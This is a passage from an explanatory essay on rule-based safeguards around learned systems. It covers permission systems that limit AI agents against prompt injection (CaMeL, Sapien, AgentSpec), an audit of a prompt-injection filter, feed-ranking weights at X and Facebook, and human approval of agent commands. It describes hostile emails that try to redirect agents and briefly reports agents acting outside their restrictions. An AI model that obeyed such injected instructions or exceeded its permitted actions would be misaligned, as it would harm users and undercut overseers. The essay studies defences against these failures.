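message = read_last_email()
address = ask_reader("surveyor's address", message)
report  = open_file("valuation.pdf")
send_mail(to=address, attachment=report)
```

CaMeL then handles the task as follows:

1. Ordinary software, called an interpreter, runs the first line and labels the message as outside data. The planning model never sees it.
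2. The reading model looks for the address in the message. If the email contains an instruction to forward every file, this model has no tool for doing so. The most it can do is return a wrong address.
3. The interpreter labels the address as outside data too, because it came from the message.
4. Before sending the report, the interpreter checks the rule for sending mail. If the rule requires a trusted recipient and this address is not one, it blocks the message or asks the officer.

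Willison's original design had no labels, so a hostile email could have replaced the surveyor's address with another. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains that CaMeL's labels also record who may read a piece of data. The interpreter can therefore stop one applicant's tax return from going to another applicant, even if both are in the address book. It can't stop the false message about an approved loan, because the agent can write that message using only data the customer is allowed to see.

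The labels can also be too restrictive. CaMeLoT, an extension of CaMeL, gives any new value the least trusted label among the data used to produce it. If a reminder includes a meeting time from a stranger's email, the reminder's whole text counts as untrusted, even if the time is harmless.

Nikolaou and colleagues point out that CaMeL checks each call only when the agent is about to make it, so a long task can fail at its last step over an approval missing from the plan. CaMeL also has no natural way to require an action, such as closing every security ticket before the agent finishes, because blocking calls can't make an agent act. CaMeLoT therefore checks the plan for such omissions before the agent starts, and returns any violation to the planning model for repair.

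The guarantee doesn't automatically extend to several agents working together. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found that even if CaMeL protects each agent, the distinction between instructions and data can disappear when one agent passes work to another. They restored the distinction by giving data a separate channel. On a version of AgentDojo for several agents, 12.9 per cent of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent when it protected each agent separately, and none with the separate channel.

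### When the permitted action is "run a script"

Suppose the bank also lets the loan officer's agent run scripts so that it can analyse spreadsheets for her. A script can send mail too. The rule about contacts still applies to the mail tool, but the software receives a script as a single call whose argument is a whole program. To apply the rule to the script, the software would have to work out from the code whether the program will contact a stranger. As with deleting files, no software can do this correctly for every program.

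A rule can still check for known signs of danger. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) describes a language in which each rule has a triggering event, a condition to check and a response. One of the paper's rules applies when an agent is about to run Python code. If the code fetches a page from a site that isn't on an approved list and outputs the content, the software prompts the user to inspect it.

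Wang and colleagues tested such rules by giving a coding agent 750 risky requests. The agent tried to run code 422 times, and the rules flagged 333 of these attempts. The rules flagged nothing in two categories, where the agent's code did not contain the requested fault. Excluding those categories, the rules flagged 333 of 364 attempts, or 91 per cent. The researchers inspected the flagged programs, found 58 to be harmless and let them run. The researchers had written the rules from descriptions of the same risks, so the rules may catch a smaller share of dangers that nobody has described. In a separate test, rules written by a language model caught 87 per cent of risky code in cases the model had not seen.

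The operator can also limit what a script can reach, whatever its code contains. In an isolated environment, or sandbox, the script might get a copy of one spreadsheet and no network connection, so it can't contact anyone and can damage only the copy. Agentao likewise adds lower-level controls on file access and shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system.

Isolation can also block useful actions. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) notes that where software enforces a rule determines which operations the software can detect and which effects it can block. The mail tool receives the recipient and text of each message, but the operating system may detect only an encrypted connection to a mail server, so its rule has to be cruder, such as "no network". The bank could use both rules by cutting scripts off from the network and sending all mail through the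 mail tool. The rule about contacts would then cover every message again, but a script could no longer download today's interest rates.

Tiffany and colleagues recommend giving agents narrow tools, because their rules can't determine whether an arbitrary program matches what the user wants. In one set of tests, they removed a general tool for running Python from every agent, including those without rules. A handful of tasks would otherwise have used it.

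Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking pose a similar problem. The position of a click alone doesn't show whether the button under it saves a draft or sends a payment. Progent can't yet handle such actions. CaMeL requires actions to be planned in advance, which is also hard for these agents. According to *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), plans for AgentDojo tasks need only 4.9 tool calls on average, whereas nobody can predict everything that might appear on a screen.

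### What the rules cost in open-ended work

Sapien's tests show both the benefit and the drawback of more detailed rules. Toolathlon, the harder of the two task collections, has 108 tasks that often take dozens of steps. Agents can use more than 600 tools in applications such as GitHub and Google Workspace. The table compares agents with no rules, agents with a list of permitted tools for each task, and agents with Sapien's rules. The Toolathlon figures come from Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash model.

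| | No rules | List of tools | Sapien |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks ruled out, AgentDojo | 0% | 83–87% | 93–95% |
| Attacks ruled out, Toolathlon | 0% | 32.4% | 64.6% |
| Average time per Toolathlon task | 548 s | 577 s | 679 s |

The lists of tools did badly on Toolathlon because the attacks there used tools that the task needed. Sapien ruled out twice as many attacks as the lists did, but more than a third were still possible.

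Its figure for AgentDojo looks worse than that of Progent, which let only 1 per cent of attacks succeed, but it comes from a much harder test that measures the rules more directly. Tiffany and colleagues assumed that an attacker already had full control of the agent, and asked whether the rules left any way to achieve the attacker's goal. Shi and colleagues tested Progent by counting successful attacks, so their result also includes the model's own resistance to hostile instructions.

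The rules made agents only slightly less useful. Agents with Sapien completed one to five fewer of AgentDojo's 97 tasks than agents without rules, depending on the model, and came within 4 per cent of their success rate on Toolathlon. Some failures came from rules that were too literal. One rule required the name "London Luxury Hotel", as written in the user's request, but the database listed the hotel as "London Luxury".

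CaMeL has reduced task performance more in some tests than in others. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that it stopped nearly all attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark with comparable task performance. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested it on 112 industrial tasks in which a coordinating agent gives work to four specialists. The share of tasks completed fell by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. They used CaMeL without any rules about who may read what, so the drop came from separating the planning from the data. Adding such rules would probably lower completion further. The smaller drop for the strongest models suggests that better planners will reduce the loss, but not that they will eliminate it.

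Better models also leave fewer attacks for the rules to stop. None of the 949 attacks in the multi-agent version of AgentDojo succeeded against GPT-5.5, even without CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that the model may still be vulnerable to attacks designed specifically for it.

### The strongest layer, if someone can write the rules

Willison argues that catching 99 per cent of attacks is a failing grade in application security, because attackers will look for the remaining 1 per cent. A rule that checks recipients against a list is more reliable, since no wording in an email can add a stranger to the list. In 2026, developers disclosed several cases of agents acting outside their restrictions, so operators have reason to want a safeguard that doesn't depend on the model's compliance. For actions that software can identify and check, such rules seem to be the strongest safeguard available.

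The software that enforces rules on an agent's actions can still contain mistakes. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a survey of permission systems for agents, found that many specify their rules formally but none comes with a proof that it enforces them correctly.

Writing the rules is the bigger problem. A bank whose agent only issues refunds can list a few tools, set a maximum amount and require each payment to return to the original account. People can write and check such rules by hand, although *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that this remains error-prone even with Progent's tools for finding mistakes. The bank can also predict what will happen if it lowers the maximum.

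For a general assistant, a language model has to write new rules for each request. The software may enforce these rules exactly, but they are a learned module's interpretation of what the user wanted. This is still better than relying on the agent itself, because the model that writes the first rules sees only the request and descriptions of the tools, and people can read the rules it writes. But the rules can't be more precise than the request. If a user writes "handle my inbox", the rules have to permit almost anything one might do with an inbox. If the user writes "reply to Bob" and has emails from two people called Bob, Sapien permits a reply to either.

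Users generally can't add this protection themselves. The designs Willison discusses in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, including CaMeL, are for developers building applications. Someone who connects a finished assistant to her mailbox depends on the permissions its developer has built in.

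## Can operators foresee what a change of rule will do?

A limit on refunds has a predictable effect because it applies to an amount of money. Many other rules apply to a score from a learned module. The rule "refuse every payment with a fraud score above 0.8" is easy to read, but operators can't tell from the rule alone how many payments it will refuse, because that depends on the module's fitted numbers. People may also behave differently once a rule changes, and other rules may cancel the change's effect.

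Operators of recommender systems, which choose and order the posts in a social media feed, face all of these difficulties. Documents leaked from Facebook and code published by X, formerly Twitter, have made many of their rules public.

### A score made from predictions

When someone opens X, the software collects candidate posts, about 1,500 of them in the 2023 version according to Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* A learned model then estimates how likely this person is to react to each post in various ways, and a short formula combines the estimates:

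```
score = w₁·p₁ + w₂·p₂ + … + wₖ·pₖ
```

Each p is the predicted probability of one reaction, such as a like or a reply, and each w is a weight the company chooses. Posts with higher scores appear nearer the top.

Suppose one candidate is a photograph of a sunset and another is a complaint about parking charges. For a certain user, the model predicts the following (the percentages are invented):

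| | Like | Repost | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunset | 20% | 3% | 1% |
| Parking | 6% | 1% | 2% |

In 2023 Twitter's weights were 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost and 13.5 for a reply. The sunset scores 0.5 × 0.20 + 1 × 0.03 + 13.5 × 0.01 = 0.265, and the complaint scores 0.31, so the complaint comes first. In the weights X published in August 2026, a reply has a weight of only 5. If nothing else changes, the sunset scores 0.18 and the complaint 0.14, so the sunset comes first.

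The two posts change places at a reply weight of 9, where both score 0.22. An engineer can work this out in a minute, but only for one user and one pair of posts. For another user who is twice as likely to reply to the complaint, the complaint stays on top even at a weight of 5. The company has to run the model on everyone's posts to find out how the new weight changes everyone's feed.

People who read the weights without the probabilities can easily misjudge their effect. X gives a like a weight of 0.5 and a report a weight of −234, and many users concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. According to *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), X's engineers added a note to the code to correct this. The weight multiplies the probability that a given viewer will report the post, which is on average more than a thousand times lower than the probability of a like. If a post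 has a 5 per cent chance of a like and a 0.005 per cent chance of a report, likes add 0.025 to its score and reports subtract about 0.012.

### Facebook's angry reaction

In 2016 Facebook let users respond to posts with "love", "haha", "wow", "sad" and "angry" as well as "like". From 2017 its ranking software counted each of the new reactions as five likes, according to internal documents described in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021).

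One employee warned that giving the angry emoji five times the weight of a like could fill feeds with more controversial posts and let in more spam and clickbait, according to The Week's *Facebook reportedly gave the angry emoji 5 times as much weight*. The warning was largely right. By 2019 Facebook's data scientists had found that posts with angry reactions were more likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news. But nobody could have calculated the size of the problem from the number five, because it depended on which posts made people angry and what they meant by the reaction. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, had encouraged users to click "angry" on posts they disliked, according to The Hill's *Facebook formula gave anger five times weight of likes, documents show*. Users who did so unknowingly promoted similar posts.

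Facebook cut the weight of an emoji reaction to four likes in 2018. In 2019 it considered cutting the weight further but abandoned the plan at the last moment. It later reduced the weight to one and a half likes, and finally set "angry" to zero. According to Nieman Lab (2021), the company's data scientists found that users then received less misinformation, "disturbing" content and "graphic violence".

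These findings come from documents that a former employee, Frances Haugen, gave to Congress and the Securities and Exchange Commission, and outsiders cannot repeat the tests. The findings still suggest that Facebook had a great deal of control over the weight but was much less able to foresee the effects of changing it. The company could change the number easily but took years to settle on one.

### Twitter's code in 2023 and X's in 2026

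Twitter published much of its ranking code in March 2023. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan examined it in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* He pointed out that Twitter had withheld the trained models and the data behind them to protect users' privacy, so outsiders could not run the system to find out why it promoted a post. The code also lacked the ranking weights, which Twitter had to publish separately because it adjusted them often and stored them elsewhere.

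X released a new system on 20 January 2026, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). At first it withheld the weights, as VentureBeat's *X open sources its algorithm* (2026) reported. On 13 August it published them, together with more of its filters and the code that trains and runs the ranking model. The table compares them with the 2023 weights, as listed by the software vendor PostEverywhere.

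| Predicted reaction | Twitter, 2023 | X, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 | 1 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 |
| Sharing a copied link | None | 20 |
| Muting, blocking or "not interested" | −74 | −31.2 to −58.8 |
| Report | −369 | −234 |

Other explicit rules remain around the model. The software removes duplicates, posts the user has already seen, and posts that come from blocked accounts or contain muted words. It multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow by 0.75. It also lowers the scores of repeated posts by one author, cutting the second to 62.5 per cent of its score and the third to 43.75 per cent, with a floor of 25 per cent for later posts.

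The larger change is in the model that makes the predictions. The 2023 model used several thousand inputs describing the user, the author, the post and earlier reactions. X (2026) claims in the notes to its May 2026 code to have "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics". A model based on Grok, the language model from X's sister company xAI, now infers relevance from the posts a user has liked, replied to and shared. An engineer who wanted the old model to ignore something could at least delete the corresponding input, but the new model may have no such input, in which case the engineer has to retrain it.

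The claim about heuristics seems too strong, though. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an AI-assisted walkthrough of the August code, lists five kinds of adjustment that the software makes after adding up the score.

X's moderation rules are also only partly explicit. Anyone can now read which labels keep a post out of strangers' feeds. But according to Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*, X has not released the Grok-based systems that predict whether a post breaks its rules, because it fears that spammers would use the information. The older code had a similar gap. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) traced the 2025 update of Twitter's original release and found 13 places where the code relied on an unpublished model, service, list or setting. The parts that filter and rank posts were among the hardest to inspect.

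### Why the weights don't reveal the effect

X's reply weight has fallen from 13.5 to 5, but replies could still affect the ranking more than before. Suppose the old model gave two posts reply probabilities of 1.0 and 1.2 per cent. Replies would then add 13.5 × 0.002 = 0.027 to the gap between their scores. If the new model is better at telling the posts apart and predicts 0.2 and 2.0 per cent, replies add 5 × 0.018 = 0.09, more than three times as much.

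Even with the same model, a sensible change of weights can fail. Li and Gao rebuilt the 2023 ranking in a simulation based on X posts about the 2024 US election, and judged each post's credibility by the websites it linked to. Changing the weights barely narrowed the gap in exposure between high- and low-credibility posts, and sometimes widened it. One might have expected a higher reply weight to help the credible posts, because replies made up 46.4 per cent of the reactions to them, compared with 33.0 per cent for low-credibility posts.

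Li and Gao attribute this to the formula's use of addition, which lets enough predicted likes make up for a lack of predicted replies, whatever the weights are. They got better results from a different kind of rule that reduces a post's score whenever its predicted replies and quotes fall below a minimum. A simulation can't establish what would happen on X, but it is a good reason to test a new weight before relying on it.

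The effect of a rule also depends on why users engage with posts. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study of 715 X users, which found that people were more likely to engage with posts they disagreed with. X's feed was therefore more likely to amplify posts that conflicted with a user's values than posts that agreed with them. A company that gives replies more weight to encourage conversation may end up with more arguments.

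Some effects don't correspond to anything in the rules. None of the weights in X's algorithm concerns politics, but *X's algorithm may influence political attitudes* (Nature Asia, 2026) describes a study of nearly 5,000 users which suggests that switching on the algorithmic feed may make people's opinions more conservative. The change persisted after users went back to a chronological feed.

### A threshold that drifts

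An operator can also get a new result without changing any rule. Suppose a bank's model gives each card payment a fraud score between 0 and 1, and a rule refuses payments above 0.8. The bank handles 100,000 payments a day, and 300 of them score above 0.8. Of these, 270 are fraudulent and 30 are honest. (The numbers are invented.)

Engineers then retrain the model. Because frauds are rare, they include each one three times in the training data. A model that fits this data well will triple the estimated odds of fraud for every payment. A payment that used to score 0.6, or odds of 1.5 to 1, now has odds of 4.5 to 1 and scores 0.82. The rule still refuses payments that score above 0.8, but these now include every payment the old model would have scored above 0.57.

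If 400 payments used to score between 0.57 and 0.8, and 130 of them were honest, the results change as follows:

| | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Payments refused | 300 | 700 |
| Frauds stopped | 270 | 540 |
| Honest payments refused | 30 | 160 |

The new model ranks the payments in exactly the same order as the old one, so a test of ranking quality would show no difference. The bank might prefer the new results, since it stops twice as many frauds, but it also refuses five times as many honest payments, and nobody there decided that it should. This is a form of the entanglement between modules that Sculley and colleagues described, with a written rule in place of the second module.

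Thresholds can also change without retraining. In *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) audited CASCADE, their own system for screening text for hostile instructions before it reaches an AI agent. CASCADE denies a text if its combined score passes one threshold and refers it to a person if the score passes only a lower one. A calibration component supplies both thresholds for each request, and by default the thresholds for the first 50 requests differ from those it supplies afterwards.

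The test collection contained many identical texts, so the effect was easy to find. CASCADE denied twelve hostile texts near the start of the run, but when the same texts came up again, it referred them to a person instead. It also allowed one harmless text early on but referred it later. In all of these cases, the decision depended on how many texts had come before.

### Rules that hide one another

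Operators usually add rules one at a time, each in response to some problem, and may not know how a new rule will combine with the existing ones. Facebook had a rule that halved the score of posts its software judged bad. This pushed most of them far down the feed. But Nieman Lab reports that a few posts had scores as high as a billion, and half a billion was still enough to put a post at the top. Halving a post's score lowers its place only if another post's score falls between the original score and the halved one.

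Another of Facebook's rules made such scores more likely. *How Facebook Fills the Feed* reports that the rule weighted live video up to 600 times as heavily as other posts until the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. A live video with the full multiplier and the penalty for bad posts would still have scored 300 times as much as an otherwise equal post with neither. Someone who knew only about the penalty would have expected it to work. After the attack, Facebook capped the multiplier at 60, which reduces the 300 to 30.

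Rules can also overlap. Suppose two spam rules would each remove 1,000 posts a day on their own, and 900 of those posts break both rules. If engineers switch off either rule, only 100 more posts get through, so each rule looks almost useless. If they switch off both for that reason, 1,100 more get through.

The effect of a rule also depends on when it runs. X's software can lift a post by a little-known author to about fifteenth place and then drop it, because the visibility rules run after the ranking. In the code they audited, Bekavac and Mayer found 36 references to settings from 2023 that the current software never reaches. Someone could change one of these settings without realizing that it has no effect.

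The audit of CASCADE followed 5,000 test texts through a complete set of layers. A rule module first checked each text for suspicious patterns. Further software then combined its result with a score based on the text's similarity to known examples, and decided what to do. The table gives the results for the version without a language model as reviewer. (Some of the figures follow by subtraction from the published ones.)

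| | Denied | Referred to a person | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule module flagged the text | 24 | 2,856 | 827 | 3,707 |
| Rule module did not flag it | 27 | 568 | 698 | 1,293 |
| All texts | 51 | 3,424 | 1,525 | 5,000 |

The rules flagged 74 per cent of the texts, but that figure overstates how many they stopped. Only 24 flagged texts were denied, which would make the rules look nearly worthless if denials were the only measure. The system's main effect was to send 68 per cent of the texts to human reviewers. An engineer who improved the rule module might therefore change the reviewers' workload without changing the number of denials.

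The 27 denials of texts that the rule module had not flagged came from a check meant to catch leaked passwords in an agent's output. The test collection contained no outputs, so the software applied the check to the first 100 characters of each input. It denied 23 harmless texts, including a question about how to reset a forgotten password.

Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş also tested a version in which a language model reviewed 1,628 of the referred texts. The model turned 1,492 referrals into denials, 49 of them wrongly. It marked another 93 texts to be allowed, but a further condition in the software blocked all 93. Making the model better at recognising harmless texts would not have cleared any of them unless that condition was also changed.

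About two-thirds of the test texts came from five templates, so the shares would probably differ in ordinary use. But the misplaced password check and the blocked suggestions are faults in how the layers fit together, and the developers found them only by following individual texts through the layers.

### Finding out before the rule takes effect

Engineers have several ways to find out what a rule change will do. The evidence that these methods help comes mostly from problems that arose where they weren't used, which is weaker evidence than a measurement of how many problems they prevent.

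The easiest way to foresee the effects of a change is a trial run without enforcement, in which the software records what a new rule or model would have done while the old one stays in use. The bank could run its retrained fraud model this way for a day and discover the 700 refusals before turning any customer away. Sharma and colleagues chose the thresholds for Anthropic's filters in a similar way. X could also calculate how many posts would change rank under a new weight, but a trial run can't show how people would respond to the new feed.

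To learn what a rule change will do, operators need to test it on randomly chosen users. Narayanan gives the example of Twitter multiplying the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four. The subscribers' reach could have grown by less or more than that, and he argues that only Twitter could know, provided it had run such a test. The 2026 code has a mechanism that could be used for this kind of test. It sorts every pair of post and viewer into one of 100 fixed groups, and X can withhold posts from some of the groups, although *A Like Is Worth 0.5* reports that the share withheld is currently set to zero.

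Random tests can still miss how authors adapt. If X tries a higher reply weight on 1 per cent of viewers, an author's total audience barely changes, so the author has no reason to write differently. Once the weight applies to everyone, provocative posts may gain many more readers, and authors may write more of them. A company can reduce this problem by testing the change on whole communities whose members mostly read each other, but it then has fewer groups to compare.

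Operators also need to keep every version of their rules and record which version, threshold and model produced each decision. These records let them trace a change in results to its cause and return to an earlier version, though they don't predict what a new rule will do. CASCADE's developers had trouble working out which thresholds had been used. Their code contained four possible values for the lower threshold, and its deployment files gave 0.42, but the test records pointed to 0.36. They couldn't establish the threshold for denials after the first 50 requests because the software had not recorded it.

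Finally, engineers can test the rules again after each retraining, even if nobody has edited them. In the fraud example, a jump in refusals from 0.3 to 0.7 per cent of payments would be an obvious warning. The bank could raise the threshold until the share returned to 0.3 per cent, but if it did this every time, the rule could not respond to a real increase in fraud. The bank would do better to compare the scores with actual fraud rates. Payments that score about 0.7 go through, so the bank eventually learns which were fraudulent. About 70 per cent of them should have been fraudulent before the retraining, but only about 44 per cent afterwards. The bank can then correct the scores and leave the rule at 0.8.

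Such tests are reliable only if their cases resemble real inputs. CASCADE caught or referred 94.8 per cent of the hostile texts in the full collection, but only 85.8 per cent after the developers removed duplicates and texts made from templates. A program that looked only at the templates' opening words would have caught 73 per cent of the hostile texts with no false alarms. An operator who retests with the same artificial cases after every retraining may therefore be falsely reassured, so the collection needs fresh examples from real use.

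## Do the people in charge of the rules have control?

Most rule layers depend on people at some point, such as a user who changes a setting, an employee who approves an action, or an administrator who picks a level of filtering. These people may have less influence over the system than they or the public believe.

### Settings that did nothing

A user who asks for "fewer posts like this" can't easily tell whether the setting has changed the feed. In *The illusion of control*, Vaccaro and colleagues (2018) gave some people a slider that was supposed to filter a feed by popularity but shuffled the posts at random. People were more satisfied with their feed when it had a control, whether or not the control worked. The fake slider raised satisfaction by about one point on a seven-point scale compared with no slider. When the results were not what people expected, they often blamed themselves.

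A larger retest by a team that included Vaccaro found a much smaller effect. In *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* (Hsu, Koshy and colleagues, 2025), 762 American adults browsed Twitter posts for a minute. Each person was randomly assigned a working slider, a fake one, a button that only swapped the first two threads, or no control. The largest difference in satisfaction between any two groups was 0.13 points on a seven-point scale, and the true difference could well be zero. Tests with 123 Twitter users produced similar results.

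Fewer than a third of the people with a slider used it. Using the fake one raised the estimated chance that a person felt in control from 8 to 12 per cent, so it misled very few people. Hsu and colleagues suggest that the effect was larger in 2018 partly because the earlier feed displayed only ten posts at a time, so even a slider that shuffled them was useful in giving people more posts to read.

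Research outside social media also gives reason to doubt that just any button will make people feel in control. *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* reports 17 experiments with 10,825 participants. Having a choice rarely made people feel more likely to get the result they wanted, unless it actually improved their chances.

### Buttons with a weak effect

Settings on real platforms usually have some effect, though often less than their labels suggest. *Meager and inadequate* describes a 2022 test of YouTube's settings by Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, with 22,722 volunteers. Each volunteer installed a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to videos, and the researchers randomly assigned the volunteers to five groups. Pressing the button sent YouTube one of its own feedback signals in four of the groups and nothing in the fifth. Research assistants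 then compared about 40,000 pairs of videos, each a rejected video and one that YouTube recommended later, and judged whether the two were too similar.

Mozilla's *Does this button work?* gives the share of these unwanted recommendations that each signal prevented:

| Signal sent to YouTube | Unwanted recommendations prevented |
|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
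| Dislike | 12% |
| Not interested | 11% |

According to Deccan Herald, YouTube replied that its controls deliberately do not filter out entire topics or viewpoints, because this could create echo chambers. The newspaper also notes that the volunteers were not representative of all users. Mozilla concedes that rejecting one video need not suppress everything on its topic.

YouTube's reply is a fair defence of "Not interested" but not of "Don't recommend channel". Software could enforce that request exactly just by checking each video's channel against a list. Yet about 0.1 per cent of later recommendations came from the rejected channel, compared with 0.4 per cent when the button sent nothing. Some volunteers may have gone back to the channel themselves, but Mozilla thinks this is unlikely to explain every case.

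The "Not interested" button did far better in another test. Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, used simulated viewers that watched many videos on one topic and then repeatedly rejected recommendations on that topic. On average, the button removed 88 per cent of those recommendations from the homepage. Mozilla's volunteers were real people who used YouTube normally, and Mozilla also counted the recommendations beside each video, where the controls work less well. The 88 per cent is probably closer to what a persistent user can achieve, and the 11 per cent to what most people get. Many never use the button, since 44 per cent of the people Liu and colleagues surveyed did not know it existed.

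*When 'For You' Isn't For You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested how long the effect lasts on TikTok. The researchers copied one account's viewing history to several others, so that all of them started with similar feeds. Cooking videos then made up 30.5 per cent of the feed for accounts that kept watching them, 16 per cent for accounts that skipped them, and 4.75 per cent for accounts that marked them "Not Interested". The last figure is about as low as for an account with no history.

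The researchers then had some accounts watch their old topic again, while matching accounts went on rejecting it. Among accounts that had only skipped the videos, the topic returned in all five runs for cooking, four of five for fitness and two of five for sports betting. It returned less often for accounts that had used the button. The software may only have been responding to what the accounts now watched, but someone trying to give up gambling needs the setting to hold when their resolve fails, and a few relapses can undo it.

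Pressing one of these buttons seems to give the learned model another input, much as an instruction does, and the platform decides how much that input counts. Many users appear to understand that this gives them little control. The people Mozilla surveyed said they did not feel in control of their recommendations.

All of these experiments concern users. The platform is the operator, and it can measure what each button does and strengthen its effect, so the results don't show that operators lack control. They do give a reason not to accept an operator's claim that its users have control.

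### Two points either way

An operator may, however, let its own employees change a model's output. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, studied how this affects people's willingness to use a model. They asked 288 people to predict the percentile ranks of 20 high-school students on a maths test, and paid them more for better predictions. Each person could use their own judgement or a statistical model that was off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

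When people had to accept the model's predictions unchanged, 32 per cent chose to use it. The share rose to 73 per cent when they could overrule half of the predictions, and to 76 per cent when they could adjust every prediction by up to 10 percentiles.

A second experiment, with 816 people online, varied the size of the permitted adjustment:

| Largest adjustment allowed | People who chose the model |
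|---|---|
| None | 47% |
| 2 percentiles | 68% |
| 5 percentiles | 71% |
| 10 percentiles | 71% |

People wanted some influence but hardly cared how much. Adjusting the model by 2 percentiles could, at best, reduce its average error from 17.5 percentiles to 15.5. People who were allowed to adjust the model made better predictions, mainly because more of them used it instead of their own, less accurate judgement.

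Dietvorst and colleagues present this as a way to get people to use a good model, and it works for that purpose. In a third experiment, people who could modify the model were also more satisfied and more likely to believe it was better than they were. These results don't prove that they overestimated their influence. But an operator could use the same method to win acceptance for a bad model. If a bank let its loan officers move each score by two points, it could claim that people make the final decisions, even though the officers could change the outcome only for applicants within two points of the cutoff.

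### Approving what the machine proposes

Other employees have full power to reject a system's output but fail to do so when they should. Researchers call this automation bias, and it affects experts too. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists assess breast X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Some suggestions were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists assessed about 80 per cent of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, and about 20 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were about 82 and 46 per cent.

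People who supervise AI agents have to make such judgements many times an hour. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask for permission by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of these requests. A perfect reviewer would also approve 97 per cent if 3 per cent of requests were bad, so this figure alone doesn't show that users are careless.

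Anthropic's tests with dangerous commands are more informative. According to Hyrax, testers caught 143 of 1,053 such commands, or 13.6 per cent. They blocked about 17 per cent early in a session, but only about 5 per cent once they had answered 50 or more requests. At the later rate, about 19 out of 20 dangerous commands go ahead with a person's approval on record. The likely cause is that people who have to click "approve" repeatedly stop paying close attention to what they approve, as Anthropic had described in an earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

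A classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent, and its performance did not decline during a session. In August 2026 Anthropic made this "auto mode" the default for most individual and team subscribers. In the company's data from real use, serious unintended harm occurred in 6.3 per cent of manually approved sessions and 2.4 per cent of auto mode sessions, although people may have used the two modes for different kinds of work. All these figures come from Anthropic, which benefits when its agents work longer without interruption. Even so, the gap between 13.6 and 89 per cent is too large to dismiss, at least for commands like those in the test.

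A black-box module now makes a decision that a person used to make, and it still misses about one dangerous command in nine. The developer keeps control mainly through decisions made before the agent starts, such as which files and networks it can reach. Anthropic describes a sandbox as safe but says it takes a lot of upkeep because every new capability needs configuring.

Governments have often relied on human approval in much the same way. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, reviewed 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms in public agencies, and argues that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect. He also finds that because everyone assumes a person will catch the errors, agencies can adopt flawed algorithms with less scrutiny and then avoid responsibility for the results. He would require agencies to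 show evidence that their form of oversight works before they use an algorithm.

### When a second look helps

Green's conclusion is too pessimistic if it means human review never works. The best counter-example comes from Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, where a statistical tool provides risk scores to staff who take calls about suspected child abuse and neglect. For a time, a technical fault made some scores wrong. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova found that staff were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

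These workers had an advantage over someone who approves commands all day. They had heard the caller and could look up the family's records, so they had their own evidence about the case. Judging calls had also been their main job since before the tool arrived. A radiologist also has independent evidence in the image, but a wrong suggestion may change how they read it.

Review also seems to work better when people review fewer and larger decisions. Hyrax reports that Claude Code's users reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent proposes before it starts. They evidently read the plans, but many of these rejections probably concern taste or cost, so they don't show how many dangerous plans people would catch. Progent's tests are slightly better evidence, because human review of its rules stopped the few attacks that had still succeeded. The reviewer had to read a short list of permissions,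 which is much easier than judging every call.

On this evidence, reviewers need information that the system doesn't have, few enough cases to think about each one, and the time and authority to say no. Having the final say is not enough on its own, as the remote worker's wrong answer about the school bus in Austin showed.

### Three levels of filter

An operator that buys a finished product may not be able to write any rules. Slack, for example, lets a company's administrators choose among three settings for the content filters on its AI features:

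| Setting | What Slack intends the filters to block |
|---|---|
| None | Nothing, though Slack's other safeguards stay on |
| Default | Prompt attacks, violent language, hate speech, sexual content and other illegal activity |
| Maximum | All of that, and profiling of particular employees, such as by performance |

If a company doesn't want managers to use the software to rank their staff, an administrator can select the Maximum setting within a minute. It covers Slack's assistant, its AI search and the feature that builds workflows from a description.

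Slack still decides nearly everything else about the filters, including what counts as hate speech and the confidence threshold for blocking a message. Administrators can't use the description of what each level is "intended to block" to predict how many harmless questions it will stop or how many harmful ones it will miss. If Slack retrains a filter, its behavior may change while the setting is still called Default.

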